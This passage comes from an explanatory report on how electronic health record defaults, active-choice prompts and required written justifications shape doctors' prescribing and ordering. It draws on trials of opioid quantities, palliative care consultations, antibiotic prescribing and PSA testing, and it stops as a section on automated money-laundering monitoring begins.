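Doctors leave defaults unchanged partly because changing them takes effort. It may take only a few seconds, but a doctor who writes thirty prescriptions in a shift may not bother over a small difference. People also take a default as a recommendation, assuming that someone with expertise chose it. The North Carolina prescriber even mistook a three-day default for the legal limit. In other cases, the doctor signs the order without looking at the field.

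Suppose three doctors each sign a prescription for the default ten tablets. The first would have preferred twelve but decided the difference was not worth the extra clicks. The second assumed that the hospital's pain specialists had chosen ten for good reasons and saw nothing unusual about the patient. The third did not look at the number. Accepting a default as good advice is a use of professional judgment, but accepting it unread leaves the decision to whoever set up the form. The three records are identical, but only the first two doctors are likely to change the number when a patient arrives with several broken bones.

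Hospitals seldom measure which of these is happening, but there are clues. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of hospital studies, describes a default that ordered a platelet count after a blood transfusion. Doctors ordered the count for 7% of patients before the default, 59.4% with it, and 7.5% after the researchers reversed it. If the default had persuaded doctors that the test was useful, some of them would presumably have kept ordering it. Effort or inattention fits the figures better, although some doctors may have taken the reversal as new advice.

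An unsuitable default can be dangerous. *Long-term impact of a geriatric prescribing context* (De Lima, DeVane and Drago) describes how a hospital discovered, after an older patient's medication-related death, that its default doses were wrong for older adults. In July 2017 the hospital introduced separate defaults for patients aged 75 and over, and within a year doses had fallen significantly for nine of the ten most commonly used drugs. Doctors generally know that older patients often need less, so ignorance probably does not explain the earlier doses. Hospitals can check whether doctors change a default more often for patients it plainly does not suit than for everyone else. If they don't, they are probably not reading it.

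### Palliative care ordered automatically

The largest trial of a default in this field concerned palliative care, which relieves the symptoms and stress of serious illness and can be given alongside treatment meant to cure. Doctors often call in palliative specialists only in a patient's last days or weeks. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) tested whether automatically ordering a consultation with them would help. The trial enrolled patients aged 65 or older with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure at 11 US hospitals between 2016 and 2018.

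Every hospital began with usual care, in which doctors ordered a consultation if they wanted one, and then switched to the default on a randomly chosen date. Scott Halpern, the trial's senior author, explained on a podcast co-hosted by Alex Smith that hospitals would not agree to join a group that never got the default.

The software created an order for a palliative care consultation at 2 p.m. on a patient's second day in hospital. It also alerted the senior doctor, listing the criteria the patient met and explaining how to cancel. The order stayed inactive for 24 hours and then went to the palliative care team unless someone had cancelled it. According to Halpern, cancelling was no harder than ordering a consultation normally was.

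The main analysis covered 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours. With the default, 43.9% had a consultation, compared with 16.6% under usual care, and consultations happened 1.2 days sooner on average. The default did not measurably change length of stay, the trial's main outcome. The median stay was 0.5% shorter, with a margin of error from 3.5% shorter to 2.5% longer. The researchers counted a death as the longest possible stay, so that an early death would not count as a good outcome, but the conventional method gave the same result.

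Length of stay was an odd measure of care for the dying. Halpern said that hospitals had paid for palliative teams because they expected shorter stays, and that he and Courtright would never use length of stay as a main outcome again. Other results probably matter more to patients. With the default, the odds of leaving hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order were 40% higher and those of discharge to a hospice were 30% higher, while deaths in hospital were similar (4.7% and 4.2%). More do-not-resuscitate orders are an improvement only if patients wanted them, which the trial did not measure. Halpern called the pattern suggestive but said it did not prove that patients got the care they wanted.

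The researchers also estimated the effect on patients who had a consultation only because of the default, about 27.3% of the total. Healio's *Default palliative care orders help more patients with COPD receive consultation* (2024) reports that their median stay was 9.6% shorter. Nobody can identify these patients, so the figure depends on a statistical model and the assumption that the default affected length of stay only through the consultation. A 9.6% reduction for 27.3% of patients would average roughly 2.6% across all patients, but the trial observed 0.5%. Both figures are within the margin of error, but the estimate is too uncertain to outweigh the overall result.

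### From an order to a consultation

The software created an order for each eligible patient, but fewer than half of them saw a specialist. Doctors cancelled about 10% of the orders, and roughly another 45% never led to a consultation. Some patients went home or died first. In other cases the palliative team had no time or gave priority to someone else. Patients and families could also decline.

The researchers had expected this. They let hospitals add staff but didn't require it, and some hospitals added a post for a year and then lost it. The researchers had first planned to include everyone aged 45 or older, but they raised the minimum age to 65 when a pilot year showed how many patients the teams would face.

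The default therefore moved part of the decision about who needed a consultation from hospital doctors to palliative teams. The teams often had to choose from a longer list than under usual care, by telephoning the doctors, screening charts or taking patients in order. Specialists may well choose better than a doctor who never thought of palliative care, but they have not met the patients, and Courtright acknowledged that the researchers do not know systematically how the teams chose.

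A hospital that measured its performance by orders would report referring 90% of eligible patients. That figure would be misleading, since about half of those patients never had the consultation. An order that nobody has acted on can also mislead the patient's own doctor, who may put off a difficult conversation because they expect a specialist to come.

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee and recorded where patients dropped out. In the clinics with the default, doctors received a message about each eligible patient and had 48 hours to opt out and give a reason before a nurse telephoned the patient to offer a visit.

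| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Eligible for a default referral | 296 |
| Doctor did not opt out | 265 |
| Patient agreed to a visit | 166 |
| Visit completed within 12 weeks | 130 |

In these clinics, 44% of patients completed a visit, compared with 8% in the others. Far more patients dropped out when the nurse called than when the doctor could opt out. Patients were entitled to refuse, so this is not necessarily a failure. Among patients who died during the study, 6.5% in these clinics had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% in the others. Quality of life did not improve, but only 78 patients completed the survey at 24 weeks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

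### What a low cancellation rate can show

Doctors in the hospital trial cancelled 9.6% of the default orders. Courtright says in a university news article, *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care* (Raeke, 2024), that this suggests the default was "generally acceptable to clinicians". That reading is fair, since cancelling was easy and few doctors objected strongly enough to do it. But the low cancellation rate does not show that doctors agreed with the other orders or had read them.

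About 17% of patients had a consultation when doctors had to request it, but when doctors had to cancel instead, they let about 90% of the orders stand. Ordering and cancelling took similar effort, so doctors with firm views should have made similar decisions under either system. Even allowing for some requests under usual care that never led to a consultation, doctors must have accepted whichever choice was pre-set for a large group of patients, perhaps seven in ten.

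Doctors in the trial cancelled the default least often for patients with dementia, according to *Randomized Evaluation of Default Access to Palliative Services (REDAPS)*, a summary by the PAIR Center, the research centre that ran the trial. *I don’t have time to sit and talk with them* (2020) reports interviews with 28 doctors at seven of the trial's hospitals. Lack of time was a strong reason for consulting specialists about patients with dementia, but most of the doctors would not request a consultation if they expected the family to resist it. The default may have helped doctors go ahead despite expected resistance, which is a poor reason for holding back. They may also have been glad to hand over the conversation, or may not have noticed the order. Any of these would keep the cancellation rate low.

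The cancellations look more like considered decisions. In about 53% of them, doctors stated that the patient had no palliative care needs at the time. The National Institute on Aging's *Can palliative care consults in hospitals improve end of life care* (2024) reports that in some cases the main team was already meeting the patient's palliative care needs. In the cancer trial, however, Parikh and colleagues found no meaningful differences in recorded characteristics between the patients whose doctors opted out and the rest. Doctors opted out for only 31 patients, and they may have known things that were not in the records.

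A better test would be for palliative specialists to assess a sample of patients without knowing which orders the doctors had cancelled. If the patients with cancelled orders had clearly fewer needs than the others, the doctors would be using the opt-out well. If both groups had similar needs, the cancellations would reflect very little judgment, however often doctors made them.

### Default doses over 46 months

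Defaults can also correct plain errors, where the doctor's preference matters less. Wang (2026) followed outpatient prescriptions at a large Chinese hospital from October 2022 to July 2026. The hospital began filling in conservatively low doses and reordered its menus to put first the routes of administration (such as by mouth or by injection) recommended in the drug's package insert. Dose errors immediately fell by 39.3% and route errors by 46.3%.

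It is less clear whether the improvement lasted. After the initial fall, route errors rose by about 2.5% a month and dose errors by 0.9%. At those rates, route errors would return to their earlier level in about two years and dose errors in four and a half. But the errors showed signs of a seasonal pattern, and once Wang allowed for it, neither type showed a statistically significant change in trend from before the defaults. Staff may have gone back to old habits, or the hospital may have started treating different patients or using drugs that had no default. The study covered one hospital and had no comparison group, so it cannot separate these explanations or rule out that something else caused part of the initial fall.

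The review that described the platelet default, however, found three studies with at least a year of data, and all three reported lasting effects. Defaults still need scheduled reviews, as Wang advises, and these should check more than the number of errors. A low default dose can be within the recommended range but too weak for the patient, and it would not be included in a count of doses outside the range.

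### Default quantities of opioids

Opioids are a harder case because the right quantity varies so much between patients. Unlike a legal limit, a default lets doctors prescribe more without breaking a rule, but it can also lead them to prescribe more than they otherwise would.

In 2015, two emergency departments in Philadelphia switched from software that required doctors to type the number of opioid tablets to a system that displayed a default of ten. Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018), in *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities*, compared 3,264 prescriptions written before and after the change. LDI's *Association Between Electronic Medical Record Implementation* (2018), a summary from a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the full distribution of quantities.

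| Tablets prescribed | No default | Default of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| 10 | 20.6% | 43.3% |
| 11 to 19 | 33.5% | 20.1% |
| 20 | 22.8% | 16.1% |
| More than 20 | 2.8% | 5.1% |

Prescriptions for ten tablets doubled, but the average quantity did not change. Many of the additional ten-tablet prescriptions probably replaced larger ones. The share of prescriptions for fewer than ten tablets also fell by a quarter, so some patients who would have received six or eight tablets apparently got ten because of a default that many people would have expected to reduce prescribing.

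The rise in large prescriptions had a different cause. The designers had set a careful default on the first screen, but doctors who wanted a quantity not listed there could open a database lookup, where the default was much higher, at 28 tablets. Half of the prescriptions for more than 20 tablets were for exactly 28.

LDI recommends setting a default at the lowest quantity that doctors already prescribe, so that it cannot lead anyone to prescribe more. That protects patients who need few tablets, but increases the risk of sending others home with too few. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, 2021) found signs of this in a randomised trial in New York. They introduced a ten-tablet default at half of 36 clinics and emergency departments, where the earlier default had usually been 30 or blank. Among 21,331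 patients, the share of prescriptions for ten tablets or fewer rose by 7.6 percentage points more than at the other sites, and the average prescription fell by about two tablets.

Overall, patients did not need significantly more repeat prescriptions or visits. But the default raised repeat prescriptions by 4.8 percentage points more among patients taking stronger opioids, such as oxycodone, than among those taking weaker ones, and emergency visits by 1.7 points more. It also increased the total amount prescribed over 30 days relative to the weaker drugs, by the equivalent of about five small oxycodone tablets. This comparison was not the study's main test, so it needs confirmation. Plausibly, though, some patients ran out while still in serious pain and then received a larger second prescription. Separate defaults for strong and weak opioids would be an obvious improvement.

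Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues randomly changed the default number of tablets at two Californian emergency departments every four weeks, using 5, 10, 15 or a blank field. HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) reports that each additional tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the average prescription, or 0.08 after adjustment. Raising the default from 5 to 15 would therefore add about one to two tablets. In one comparison, which Bachhuber and colleagues identify as ten tablets against twelve, the lower default went with a higher average. Twelve was one hospital's usual setting, not one of the randomly assigned quantities, so a difference between the hospitals may explain the result.

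These effects are small compared with the rise in generic prescribing that Harrison and Patel described. Doctors rarely mind which manufacturer's version of a drug a patient gets, but they often have a view about how much pain relief a broken wrist requires. Defaults seem to have less influence where doctors have their own opinion. This is reassuring, but it also means that defaults will do less to correct wrong opinions.

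### Making the user choose

The main alternative to a pre-set choice is active choice, in which the software requires a decision but suggests no answer. The simplest form is a blank quantity field that the doctor has to fill in. This prevents doctors from accepting a pre-set number without reading it, although they can still type the same number for every patient out of habit.

Studies of removing opioid defaults have had mixed results. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, found that prescribing fell in one emergency department after it removed the default quantity for its most commonly prescribed opioid. They compared only the four months before and after, without a control group. In an earlier study that Delgado and colleagues cite, removing a 15-tablet default increased the quantity supplied. The effect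 of removing a default presumably depends largely on whether it was above or below what doctors would have chosen.

An average can also fail to show the main advantage of a blank field, which is that doctors can fit the quantity to the patient. In *By Default*, Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues (2018) found that quantities became more varied after an emergency department removed a default of 20 tablets. They suggest that doctors may have begun giving fewer tablets for minor conditions and more for severe ones. If so, the default had been making prescriptions too uniform for patients' needs. But quantities would also have become more varied if each doctor had returned to a personal habit. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to check whether patients with similar injuries received similar quantities.

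Other studies use "active choice" to mean a prompt that asks a doctor to accept or decline a particular treatment. The review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* describes three such studies by one American group. The prompts increased orders for cancer screening and flu vaccination, but increased prescriptions of cholesterol-lowering statins only when doctors also saw how they compared with their peers.

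Later trials of statin prompts are consistent with that. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* reports that a prompt with monthly peer comparisons raised new statin prescriptions in primary care by 5.5 percentage points. *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* reports that prompts made no difference among 82 cardiologists. But a prompt that appears only for patients who qualify for a statin implicitly recommends one, so these trials show more about reminders than about letting doctors decide without a suggestion.

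A simple calculation helps in choosing between a default and a blank field. Let *d* be the share of patients for whom the default is right, *j* the share for whom the doctor's own choice would be right, and *u* the share of defaults that doctors accept unread. If doctors who read the default choose as well as they would with a blank field, the share of right decisions with a default is

*ud* + (1 − *u*)*j*,

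compared with *j* under active choice. The default does better whenever *d* is greater than *j*, regardless of how many doctors are paying attention. Suppose doctors choose correctly for 80% of patients and accept half of all defaults unread. A default that suits 95% of patients raises the share of right decisions to 87.5%, while one that suits 50% lowers it to 65%. Inattention makes a good default more useful and a bad one more harmful.

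The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious and ignores the time it takes to fill in a blank field. It still supports a default for generic drugs, where few patients need anything else, and a blank field for opioid quantities after injuries that range from a sprain to a crushed hand. A hospital could also set a separate default for each common injury, which would raise *d* but leave the hospital with more defaults to maintain.

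### Steering professionals without telling them

Montoy and colleagues changed the opioid defaults unannounced and did not tell the doctors about the study, according to the trial record in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *EMR Defaults to Nudge Opioid Prescribing*. The secrecy had a scientific purpose, because doctors who knew their prescribing was being monitored might have prescribed differently. But it also illustrates a general objection to defaults, which is that doctors who sign for a default quantity are responsible for the prescription even though they may not know that anyone has tried to influence their decision. An alert makes that attempt visible, so the doctor can dispute it.

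The usual reply is that the influence is unavoidable. In Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020), Montoy said that every electronic health record in the country already had default settings for opioid prescriptions. Most were there before anyone studied their effects, so leaving them alone would also steer doctors, but with less thought. The same applies to palliative care, where the old default was no consultation unless a doctor asked for one.

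This reply is persuasive about most forms, but a quantity field can be blank, as it was in one arm of Montoy's own study. Even where a form needs some default, that need does not justify choosing a particular one or keeping the choice secret. Hospitals can tell staff what they have changed and why. *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed* reports on a department that announced it was cutting its default from 20 tablets to 12. The average quantity per opioid prescription still fell by 14%. The study had no control group, but it gives no reason to think that a default must be secret to work.

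The alert in the palliative care trial also showed the doctor why the patient qualified and how to cancel. A prescribing form could similarly display a short note beside the quantity, such as "usual supply for a wrist fracture, set by the pain team in March". Doctors would then know whose advice they were taking and who to call if it seemed wrong.

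## Requiring a written reason

Doctors can change a default without giving a reason, but some software lets them proceed only after they give one, which colleagues may be able to read. A doctor who wants to prescribe an antibiotic that interacts with warfarin to a patient taking it might type "resistant to the alternatives, halving warfarin, daily blood tests". This is still a soft stop because nobody else has to agree, but it requires more than a click.

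### Thinking, effort and exposure

A doctor who prescribes from habit may stop to think when asked for a reason and find that there isn't a good one. The effort of typing is a cruder influence because it discourages good orders as well as bad ones. The possibility that colleagues will see the reason can sway even a doctor who already knows it is weak, for example that the patient insisted.

Requiring a written reason may change conduct by making doctors think, by adding effort, or by exposing their reasons to colleagues, and a hospital needs to know which. If it is thinking, a private text box is enough. If it is effort, a slow screen would work equally well, and the hospital should worry that patients who need the drug might not get it. If it is exposure, the reason has to appear where colleagues will see it. The best-known trials combined all three influences, but a trial could separate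 them by randomly assigning doctors to type a private reason, type a visible one, or wait for as long as typing would take.

### The antibiotic trial

Antibiotics do not work against the viruses that cause colds, flu and most cases of bronchitis, but doctors often prescribe them for these illnesses. Meeker, Linder and colleagues tested three ways to reduce this prescribing over 18 months with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles (*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, 2016). They randomly assigned each practice to one or more of these interventions or to none, and taught all the clinicians the prescribing guidelines.

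Under "suggested alternatives", the software listed treatments other than antibiotics. Under "accountable justification", it prompted the clinician to type a reason and copied the answer into the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, "No justification given" appeared in the record. Under "peer comparison", clinicians received a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with the lowest rates among their colleagues.

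The table shows the share of visits for these illnesses at which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic. The follow-up used its own statistical model, so its first figures differ slightly from the trial's last ones.

| Practices | Start of trial | End of trial | Start of follow-up | A year after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
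| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

During the trial, prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with written justification than in the control practices, by 5.2 points more with peer comparison, and by 5.0 points more with suggested alternatives, though the last difference could be due to chance. Prescribing in the control practices fell by 11 points without any of these interventions, perhaps because of the teaching or because clinicians knew that researchers were watching. More than half of the improvement in the group required to write justifications would therefore probably have happened without that requirement.

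*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, an earlier pilot of the same three interventions covering a few thousand visits, is a further reason for caution. Prescribing of antibiotics for illnesses that do not need them fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but the researchers could not attribute the fall to any of the interventions.

### What happened when the prompt disappeared

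Linder and colleagues then switched off the devices and followed the clinicians for 12 months. *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, an article from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, reports that prescribing rose in all three groups that had used a device and continued to fall among the controls. The justification group had been 8.1 points below the controls, but after a year it was only 1.6 points below, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The peer comparison group was still 5.5 points below, a statistically significant difference.

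Linder and colleagues suggest that the groups may have differed because peer comparison made careful prescribing part of clinicians' professional self-image. They also suggest that clinicians would quickly notice a missing prompt but might not notice that an email had stopped coming. Clinicians who thought their prescribing was still being compared with their colleagues' would have had a reason to prescribe carefully without adopting the norm, so the difference does not establish that clinicians adopted it only under peer comparison.

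The rise in the justification group is just as hard to interpret. The clinicians had learned the guidelines and presumably still knew them, so ignorance is unlikely to explain it. But the prompt had reminded them of the guidelines as well as asking for a reason. A doctor who believes that bronchitis does not need antibiotics may still prescribe them at the end of a long day if nothing on the screen reminds them. The follow-up therefore shows that the improvement depended on the prompt, but not that the clinicians had only been complying reluctantly.

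Whether the effect of peer comparison lasts is also less certain than it appears from the table. The practices that received it began the trial about four points below the controls, so part of the remaining gap may predate the emails, although the follow-up's model adjusted for differences between practices. The clinicians were volunteers, and a year of follow-up is short compared with a career. The measure also depends on the diagnosis a doctor records. Any doctors who had recorded a sinus infection instead of bronchitis to avoid the prompt would have had no reason to do so once it was gone, so some of the later rise could reflect more honest coding.

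The effects of other peer comparison programmes have been less lasting. CIDRAP reports that in an earlier programme, inappropriate prescribing returned to its old level after the feedback stopped. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covers 260,900 visits to 29 practices that received teaching and peer comparison. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits before the programme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback ended. About half of the reduction was lost, and without a control group it is unclear how much of the rest was due to the programme.

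### When a reason comes too easily

Brian Strom's team, which ran the trial of the hard stop on warfarin and an antibiotic, also tested an alert that required a response. Warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen each raise the risk of bleeding, and taking them together raises it further. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts about the combination. One was a commercial message that needed no answer. The other asked for a "reason for override", according to the trial's registration, *Warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs NSAID customized alert*.

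Clinicians dropped the drug that had triggered the alert in 25% of cases when they had to respond and in 28% when responding was optional. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 22% higher with the required response, but the margin of error ran from 31% lower to more than double. Requiring a response could still have a modest benefit, but one much smaller than the hard stop's.

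Requiring a reason works for antibiotics but not for painkillers prescribed with warfarin, probably because acceptable reasons are much easier to give for the painkillers. A doctor prescribing an antibiotic for a cold can write almost nothing that a colleague would accept. But a doctor prescribing a painkiller with warfarin can nearly always write that the patient needs pain relief and that someone will watch for bleeding, whether or not this is true. If this explanation is right, asking for a reason works best where good reasons are rare, which is also where a hard stop would do the least damage.

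Giving a reason is even easier when the software offers a list of ready-made answers. In the kidney disease trial whose alert came with an order already ticked, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%). According to *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, the three most common reasons, which made up 88% of all overrides, were that the doctor would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Doctors could also postpone the alert to the next visit without giving a reason, and did so 182 times.

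The researchers take the stock answers as a sign that doctors had read the advice and had sound clinical grounds for waiting. That is plausible for many of the doctors, because one high reading is a poor basis for changing treatment. But each answer takes one click and describes a future action that the doctor doesn't have to carry out, so the record looks the same whether the doctor meant to repeat the measurement or just wanted to close the box.

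Ninety-eight typed comments are more informative, though one was only "x". Some gave facts that the software had missed. One doctor wrote "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the type of drug the software was recommending had caused a dangerous swelling. Another wrote "Never met him yet. This field is too early". The alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart, usually before examining the patient, when the doctor could not yet make the judgment it required.

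The alert still seems to have helped. Doctors who received it took the recommended action for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% for doctors who did not, and their patients' blood pressure fell more. But these doctors often dismissed the alert and then placed the order elsewhere in the system, so the reasons they logged were a poor record of what they decided.

### What the recorded reasons are worth

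*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) draws on a year of data from ten American health organisations and lists several purposes for recording a reason. The reason can influence the prescriber, show the pharmacist that the prescriber knows about the interaction, help the organisation find bad alerts, and provide evidence if a patient later sues. These purposes require different information, so "aware of interaction" may be enough for a lawyer but almost useless to a pharmacist.

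The ten organisations offered 177 different reasons between them, and the number at each site ranged from three to 100. At seven sites the list included reasons that made no sense for a drug interaction, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", often because the site used one list for every kind of medication alert. Doctors picked such reasons almost 85,000 times, and some were probably choosing whatever was nearest the top of the list.

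Requiring a reason was not associated with fewer overrides either. Doctors overrode 93% of interaction alerts at the two sites that required a reason every time, compared with 90% at the eight sites where it was optional. This is weak evidence because the sites differed in many other ways, but it is consistent with Strom's result.

Pharmacists are the colleagues most likely to need these reasons. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* (2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six medical centres for American veterans. Prescribers had to give a reason when overriding alerts for the most serious interactions, but 53% of the responses amounted to "no reason provided". The researchers rated only 20% of the reasons given for overriding serious interaction alerts as useful to a pharmacist checking the order.

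Promises to monitor the patient or take precautions were the most common type of reason in Wright and colleagues' data, at about 40% of those recorded. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* checked patients' charts to see whether doctors kept such promises. Of 121 otherwise appropriate overrides for which the doctor chose "Will monitor as recommended", only 43 (35.5%) led to the monitoring. Doctors kept 21 of 35 promises to adjust a dose.

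Doctors who gave no explanation often had better support in the chart. In 80 cases the doctor chose "Other" and left the text box empty, and the reviewers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them. The two results are not strictly comparable, because finding a possible reason in a chart is easier than ordering a test on time. Still, a manager who audited only the override log would have accepted the unkept promises to order tests and questioned the doctors who left the box empty.

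A recorded reason can put patients at risk by giving false assurance. Suppose a pharmacist sees "will monitor" beside a dangerous drug combination and therefore releases the drugs without telephoning the doctor. If nobody then orders the blood test needed for monitoring, the patient has neither the test nor the check that the call would have provided. Wright and colleagues describe a similar risk with answers such as "defer to pharmacist", because the system may not notify the pharmacist that the decision has been left to them.

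Clinicians sometimes make up entries. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, a doctor describes getting the same pop-up as four weeks earlier and having to enter new data before prescribing, so "you are just going to make it up". A nurse in the same study recorded emptying a catheter bag at 9.59 pm, when it had happened at 11 pm, because the software closed the day at 10 pm.

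When the doctor chooses "will monitor", a fairly simple remedy for empty promises is to offer the blood test in the same window, so that the doctor can order it immediately. Only one of the ten organisations had done this, and only for a few interactions. To check other reasons, someone has to read a sample and compare it with the chart. Similarly, FINRA's good practice for soft blocks on trading desks is to have a supervisor review the reasons separately.

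### Fewer tests or fuller paperwork

Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, applied the antibiotic trial's approach to tests and treatments that older patients often do not need. They randomised 60 primary care practices in and around Chicago, with 371 clinicians. All received brief teaching, and half also received alerts for 18 months from September 2020.

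The alerts warned against prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood tests for prostate cancer in men aged 76 or over, urine tests in women aged 65 or over without a recorded reason, and lowering blood sugar too far in diabetic patients aged 75 or over. They described the harms to patients, and the PSA alert added that most of the clinician's colleagues rarely or never ordered the test for men of that age. If a clinician went ahead with a PSA or urine test, the software asked for a justification, which appeared in the chart under its own heading. If the clinician left the box empty, the chart read "No justification given", as in the antibiotic trial. HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests* reports that the PSA alert warned clinicians that the record would note an unjustified test.

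| Patients per 100 each year | Alerts, before | Alerts, after | Teaching only, before | Teaching only, after | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA test | 32.0 | 28.5 | 28.2 | 32.4 | −8.7 |
| Urine test without a recorded reason | 33.7 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 24.9 | −5.5 |
| Diabetes treated too intensively | 20.0 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 | −1.4 |

The PSA result was a difference of about nine percentage points between the groups, not the 9% decrease HealthDay describes. Most of the difference came from a rise in testing in the practices without alerts, and the alerts seem mainly to have prevented such a rise. This is still a benefit if the additional tests would have led to pointless biopsies.

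The urine result is more ambiguous. A test counted as unjustified if the clinician had not recorded a relevant symptom or diagnosis, so clinicians could improve the figure by recording one and still ordering the test. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that the alert reduced poor documentation but not necessarily testing. Among all older women who visited the practices, the drop in urinalysis was only about one per 100 larger than in the comparison group, so most of the apparent improvement may have been in documentation.

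The smallest effect was on diabetes treatment, where the alert did not ask for a written reason. That might suggest that the reason matters, but the tasks also differ. A doctor can skip a PSA test by doing nothing, whereas reducing a patient's diabetes medicine means changing a treatment that appears to be working. The other studies that Persell and colleagues cite do not settle the question. In one trial, plainer alerts that did not request a justification did not significantly reduce unnecessary care, but in a non-randomised study, a simple recommendation against PSA screening did reduce screening. It is still unclear how much of Persell and colleagues' own result came from asking for a written reason.

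The diabetes alert may also have worsened blood sugar control in some patients. Persell and colleagues checked how many patients with tightly controlled blood sugar later had poor control, defined as an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over about three months) above 9%. With alerts, this rose from 5 of 499 patients before the trial to 22 of 782 at the end. With teaching only, it went from 10 of 406 to 11 of 668. After adjustment, the alerts added about 0.5 cases per 100 patients, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 1.2. Emergency visits for high blood sugar did not increase.

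The numbers are small, and since the alert required no justification, they are not evidence against written reasons. But they point to a weakness that alerts requiring written reasons share. Both kinds push clinicians in only one direction. The software asked doctors to justify ordering a PSA test but not withholding one, and it asked clinicians in the antibiotic trial to justify prescribing but not refusing. Where withholding care can also do harm, as with diabetes medicines, a hospital that asks clinicians to justify providing it should also measure what happens when they withhold it. The PSA trial was too short to detect late cancer diagnoses.

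The researchers switched off the alerts after 18 months. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that over the next year PSA testing rose again among the clinicians who had received the alerts, and the small difference in diabetes treatment disappeared, but the improvement in urine testing lasted. Clinicians had been asked for a reason for both PSA and urine tests, so asking for a reason does not by itself determine whether a change lasts. Perhaps clinicians had become used to recording a symptom before ordering a urine test, while men continued to ask for PSA tests. The researchers recommend leaving such alerts on, or showing them less often to limit alert fatigue.

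### Whether enforcement weakens motivation

A more serious worry than fading is that outside enforcement may damage people's own reasons for behaving well, which economists call motivation crowding. The standard example is Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They introduced a small fine at six of ten Israeli day-care centres for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and remained high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently begun to think of lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the teachers.

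A written reason could have a similar effect. A doctor who used to feel uneasy about prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic might come to feel that typing a sentence settles the matter. If so, conduct should get worse while the requirement is in place, or be worse after its removal than among colleagues who never had it. A return to the colleagues' level would show only that the requirement's effect had ended.

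The antibiotic trial does not fit the day-care pattern. Prescribing fell while the software asked clinicians to justify it, and a year after the request was removed, they still prescribed slightly less than the controls and less than half as often as before the trial. In the study by Persell and colleagues, the two groups' diabetes treatment became indistinguishable, but the group that had had alerts did no worse. In the antibiotic trial, however, prescribing rose by about four points in the justification group during the follow-up year and fell by more than two among the controls. If those trends had continued for another six months, the justification group would have been prescribing more than the controls. Linder and colleagues ended their follow-up just before the period that would have been most informative about crowding out.

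Some evidence on professionals does resemble the day-care result, but it concerns money. In *The impact of removing financial incentives from clinical quality indicators*, Lester and colleagues (2010) studied 35 facilities run by the American health system Kaiser Permanente. While the facilities earned bonuses for screening diabetic patients for eye disease, the screening rate rose from 84.9% to 88.1%. Within four years of losing the bonus, it had fallen to 80.5%. Cervical cancer screening also fell below its starting level. The study had no comparison group, and managers may have moved staff to work that still earned a bonus, which would lower the screening rate even if doctors' attitudes to screening hadn't changed.

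A fine also conveys a different message about the duty than a request for reasons does. The day-care centres charged a small fine for lateness and asked for no explanation. The PSA alert described possible harm to the patient and prompted the doctor to justify the decision, which is a reminder of the duty. A drop-down list that always offers "will monitor" is closer to the fine, because the doctor can get past it with one click. If crowding does occur among professionals, hospitals should probably look for it first among doctors who use such lists every day.

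## Automated monitoring for money laundering

A bank analyst who decides whether a payment is suspicious has usually never met the customer, whereas a doctor who writes a reason for an order usually knows the patient. The analyst is reviewing the payment only because software flagged it.

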